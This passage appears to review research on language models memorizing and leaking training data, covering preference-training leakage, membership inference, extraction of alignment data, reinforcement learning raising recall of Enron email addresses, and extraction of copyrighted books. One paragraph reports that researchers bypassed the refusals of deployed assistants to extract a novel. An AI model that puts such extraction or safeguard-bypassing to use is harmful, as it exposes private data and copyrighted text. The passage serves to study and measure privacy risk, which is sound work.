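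IPO trains the model directly on the preferred and rejected texts, without a score in between. Pappu and colleagues applied IPO to Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two of Google's open models, and used the original pre-trained models as controls.

| Training on the preference data | Full examples memorized | File paths memorized |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF through a reward model, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
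| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

They conclude that RLHF is safer than direct preference learning for developers worried that a model will repeat sensitive preference data, but that developers should weigh this against the extra computation it requires. The preprint also suggests including data collected from users when training the reward model, in a sentence that the ICLR version omits.

The evidence for this conclusion comes almost entirely from the full examples. The invented file paths were the part of the dataset designed to resemble personal information, and IPO memorized hardly more of them than RLHF did. A rate of 0.6% is about nine examples. The paper does not explain why IPO memorized so many lines of code and so few paths, when direct fine-tuning did the reverse.

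The comparison also uses different models for the two methods. Gemini Nano-1 had extra training on 14 billion tokens of public code, much of it arranged as gap-filling exercises, and its control was also fine-tuned on code. The Gemma controls were only pre-trained. If they were worse at filling gaps, they would have guessed fewer targets, and more of the IPO models' correct completions would have counted as memorized. The paper lists no learning rates, training lengths or benchmark scores for the IPO runs, so it's hard to tell whether those models were trained as intensively as the directly fine-tuned ones. A fair test would run both methods from the same starting model and compare them at equal performance.

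Pappu and colleagues didn't test Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a better-known relative of IPO. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, using the same base models for DPO and for RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But they measured something different, the success of membership inference attacks, in which an attacker who already has a text tries to work out whether it was in the training data. An attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

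When Mistral-7B was trained on preference pairs from the programming site Stack Overflow, the attack scored 0.93 against DPO and 0.52 against PPO. On film reviews the scores were 0.56 and 0.51, perhaps because the task was so easy that the model had little need to learn individual examples.

The attack of Feng and colleagues suits DPO particularly well. DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

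where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before DPO, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant. Training therefore widens the gap between the two ratios, and the attack looks for exactly this gap. An older attack that only checks how probable the preferred answer is scored 0.58 against DPO and 0.51 against PPO, so the difference persists but is much smaller. Both results support the direction of the conclusion about RLHF, without showing that a DPO model would output the text when prompted.

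The formula also suggests that leakage depends on whether the sensitive text is in the preferred or the rejected answer. The invented file paths were always in the preferred completions. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) instead put invented private identifiers in the rejected answers and trained a small Gemma model with DPO. This made the identifiers less likely to appear than in a model that had never trained on them. Their average log-probability per token fell from −7.3 to between −11.8 and −31.9, depending on how many pairs with identifiers the training data contained. The runs were short and used three random seeds, and Yang and colleagues did not try to extract the identifiers.

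A developer who collects accepted and rejected code suggestions can't count on secrets being only in the rejected ones. Training a model to give a text a lower probability can also reveal that the text was in the training data. Feng and colleagues treated an unusually low probability as a sign that a rejected answer had been used in training, and this attack scored 0.76 against DPO on the Stack Overflow data.

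## Leakage by meaning, and leakage that later training brings out

Discoverable extraction and its probabilistic version both test for a training example's wording, which sometimes hardly matters. If a developer pays for a large set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, a competitor who gets reworded versions of them has most of what the developer paid for.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero and colleagues (2025) looked for leaks of this kind in alignment data, the examples developers use after pre-training to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Federico Barbero led the research, and Hayes and Shumailov led the project. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference.

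### Matching by meaning

Chat models process conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. These markers are usually introduced only after pre-training, so an open model given only the start of the template tends to write a question like those in its alignment data, followed by an answer. Barbero and colleagues generated a million such outputs with OLMo 2 and compared them with the model's 939,344 fine-tuning question-and-answer pairs, which are public. The approach suits open models because the provider of a closed model fills in the template itself.

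To compare texts by meaning, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Barbero and colleagues counted an output as memorized if its closest training example scored at least 0.95. For comparison, they also used string similarity with a cutoff of 0.90, which corresponds to the 10% edit distance that Pappu and colleagues allowed.

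Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts extraction from OLMo 2 by at least a factor of ten. One of their pairs of model output and training example scores 0.986 by meaning and 0.699 by string, so only the embedding test counts it. Another pair scores 0.97 by meaning and 0.43 by string. Both texts in that pair contain the same question about a bank loan in almost the same words, but only one includes multiple-choice options and working.

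The string test clearly missed the loan question, and comparing only the questions would have caught it. Other pairs above the cutoff are more debatable. In one, which scores 0.97, both texts ask for a list of numbers to be rounded to the nearest power of two, in much the same words, but the numbers are different. Another pair scores 0.95 because both texts are strings of short algebra exercises with the same odd phrasing, although every equation is different.

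Whether these pairs are leaks depends on what needs protecting. A competitor can train on an exercise with new numbers about as well as on the original. For a phone number or a password, the exact characters are the secret, so a close match in meaning may reveal nothing. Memorizing an example usually means retaining information specific to it, and a template that recurs in thousands of training examples isn't specific to any one of them.

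### The missing comparison with unseen data

Barbero and colleagues don't report how closely the outputs match similar questions that OLMo 2 never trained on. Without that comparison, a high score can mean either that the model memorized a particular example or that it learned to write the kind of exercise common in the dataset. Searching more than 900,000 examples for the closest one also makes a high score more likely by chance.

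The scores are hard to interpret as percentages. For example, two questions about different songs from different musicals score 0.75. Even when OLMo 2 13B received only the marker that begins a document, with no chat template, its outputs had an average best score of 0.857. Adding the start of the template raised the average to 0.892. The increase supports the idea that the template steers the model towards its alignment data, but it doesn't distinguish memorization from similarity of style.

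*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) likewise reports that its embedding scores can't separate leakage from legitimate similarity. But its results give a reason to keep such scores, which can detect changes that a check for exact copies would miss. When applied weakly to Pythia 2.8B, the paper's method for suppressing memorized text reduced exact copying, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning without being exact copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%.

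Held-out questions written by the same process as the training questions would give a fairer cutoff, much as Cooper and colleagues use unseen passages to set a threshold for exact text. If the outputs were as close to the held-out questions as to the training questions, the high scores would be evidence that the model had learned a style. The verbatim and nearly verbatim matches would still need another explanation.

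The chat template can also hide memorization. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that putting a training prefix inside a chat template substantially lowered the measured rate, because the model then had to produce the suffix as a reply instead of continuing the text. A template helps bring out text that the model learned in that format, but it can understate memorization of ordinary documents.

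### Training another model on the outputs

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the outputs were useful as training data. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B once on the original dataset and once on about 930,000 extracted examples that they had filtered and processed with Gemini 2.5.

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
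| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Instruction following (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The model trained on the extracted data did about as well as the one trained on the original data on most benchmarks, but clearly worse on instruction following. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the extracted data included too few examples of that skill. The released OLMo 2 model scored 65.6% on the instruction-following benchmark, about six points higher than the model retrained on the original data.

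This is good evidence that someone with access to an open model can recover much of the value of its alignment data. It is weaker evidence of memorization, because developers often train one model on another's outputs (distillation), and entirely new questions with good answers could also have produced these scores. Gemini 2.5 may also have contributed to the scores, since it is a stronger model than the one that wrote the examples.

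### Questions repeated after reinforcement learning

Barbero and colleagues found a more surprising result with reinforcement learning. They drew 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers made by training Qwen2.5-7B on problems with checkable answers. In some outputs, the model repeated a training question verbatim, such as a request to divide one particular polynomial by another, then wrote its own reasoning and the correct answer.

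They also compared the probability of each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions became more probable, and some rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. If these are the chances of seeing a question in a single output, the rise increases the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 outputs from one in a million to 63%.

Pappu and colleagues had found that their model memorized fewer than 0.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts. This is compatible with the results of Barbero and colleagues, who show that such leakage happens but give no rate for verbatim repetition. The 0.5% rate also comes from a different model and kind of training. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained without a KL penalty, and Pappu and colleagues found more prompt memorization when the penalty was weaker.

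It isn't obvious why reinforcement learning should make the questions more probable at all, since it rewards only the answers. Barbero and colleagues offer a possible mechanism, which they call speculation. Suppose that a training step makes answer $A$ more probable after question $Q$ and changes the model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the effect on the question is roughly

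$$\log P(Q;\theta')\approx\log P(Q;\theta)+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log P(A\mid Q;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log P(Q;\theta).$$

The last term is positive if the change that makes the answer more likely also tends to make the question more likely. This is plausible for a mathematics problem and its solution because they share symbols and vocabulary. But the same change could also make mathematics problems outside the training set more likely. Measuring the probability of comparable unseen problems before and after training would show how much of the increase is specific to the training questions.

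The model may also have memorized some of the questions before reinforcement learning began. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public benchmark. It completed 21.2% of the questions exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any questions from a benchmark released later. The result shows that Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero's starting model, had memorized public mathematics problems, although MATH-500 isn't Open-Reasoner-Zero's training set. Barbero and colleagues likewise found that OLMo 2 was more likely to repeat alignment examples when similar ones had occurred earlier in training.

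Wu and colleagues' findings also weaken a second retraining result. Barbero and colleagues extracted questions from a reinforcement learning model, used them to train Qwen2.5-7B again, and got scores comparable to those from the original questions. Their four benchmarks included MATH-500 and AMC, and Wu and colleagues found signs of both in Qwen2.5's pre-training data. On MATH-500, even training with random rewards raised the score of a mathematical version of Qwen2.5. Matching scores on such benchmarks therefore don't show that the extracted questions were as good as the originals.

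### Memorized text that becomes easier to reach

If reinforcement learning can bring out text from an earlier training stage, a test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar and colleagues (2025) found a related effect, which they called "assisted memorization". Some email addresses in the training data could not be extracted from one version of a model but could be after it trained on other, similar text.

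Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, found that later training can increase leakage without involving private data. They trained three chat models with reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions, such as the birthdays of little-known people listed on Wikipedia. None of the questions contained an email address. Before and after training, they tested whether the models could supply the addresses of 200 Enron employees, leaving out addresses that followed an obvious pattern such as firstname.lastname. They measured recall, the share of the 200 addresses that a model produced within ten attempts. In a separate test, they asked the models for any Enron addresses they could produce.

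| Model | Of the 200 addresses, produced before training | Produced after training | Real addresses listed in the open-ended test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 before, 83 after |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 | 27 | 5 before, 65 after |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | none before, 16 after |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, recall rose from 0.155 to 0.370. Its refusal rate stayed at 8.78%, so the increase didn't come from fewer refusals. The other two models refused somewhat less often than before.

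Zhang and Mireshghallah also invented 100 employees and addresses for them, and recall of these decoy addresses stayed at zero. This rules out one kind of false positive, but the decoys were hard to guess because each combined part of a name with a two-digit number. A model that had become better at guessing the less obvious patterns in real Enron addresses would still have scored zero on the decoys.

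The reward may also have contributed by teaching the model to offer several guesses, because a response earned full marks if the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. Before training, 82.0% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed in the open-ended test were real, compared with 82.2% afterwards. The model was no less accurate, but it may have written longer lists. The paper does not report output lengths, which would help settle this.

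The reported figures come from the version of each model with the highest recall, so they are closer to a worst case than to a typical result. The training used no KL penalty, and there was no comparison run with one. The evidence also covers only one collection of text and one type of personal data. Even so, it shows a gap in the code experiments. Pappu and colleagues counted how many of the 319 full examples memorized in fine-tuning were still memorized after reinforcement learning, so they would have missed any examples that became extractable during it.

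Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found a similar effect with books and ordinary fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of the words in 81 copyrighted books, counting only matches of at least five words, and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced an average of 48.5% of the words in books by other authors.

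Most of that average comes from short matches, as 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words. Runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6% of the matches, or roughly 3% of a typical book. That share was much higher for a few books. For GPT-4o, such runs covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reactivates text memorized in pre-training. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as training on Murakami's, while training on machine-written stories brought out very little. They say this is because Woolf's novels were probably in the pre-training data. But the machine-written stories are simple and differ in style from literary fiction, which may explain part of the difference.

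Better evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both with and without instruction tuning. The version without it reproduced up to 92.0% of a book by the same five-word measure. Instruction tuning lowered the figures to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised them again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Instruction tuning evidently made much of the text harder to extract without removing it.

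### Deployed assistants and ordinary use

Refusals and output filters in deployed assistants don't always prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four assistants in August and September 2025, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially refused, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards, which wasn't necessary for Gemini or Grok.

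Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The same procedure failed on a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, as expected if the matches come from memorization. Ahmed and colleagues don't rank the assistants, because they used different settings for each and usually reported one run per book. A low figure may also understate memorization. GPT-4.1 tended to refuse after the first chapter, and a more persistent procedure recovered more text from it.

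Models reproduce much less memorized text for people who aren't trying to extract it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) prompted three open models with natural sentences and with training prefixes. At most 0.03% of responses to natural sentences were at least 50 tokens long and matched the training data in full, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% of responses to training prefixes. With no prompt, or just one common word, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did with prefixes, but most of it was licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the data.

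None of those three models was a chat assistant. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni and colleagues (2024) studied assistants' answers to everyday requests, using text on the web as a stand-in for the unknown training data. The overlap between answers and web text varied widely. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of an answer matched text on the web, often in pieces from several sources.
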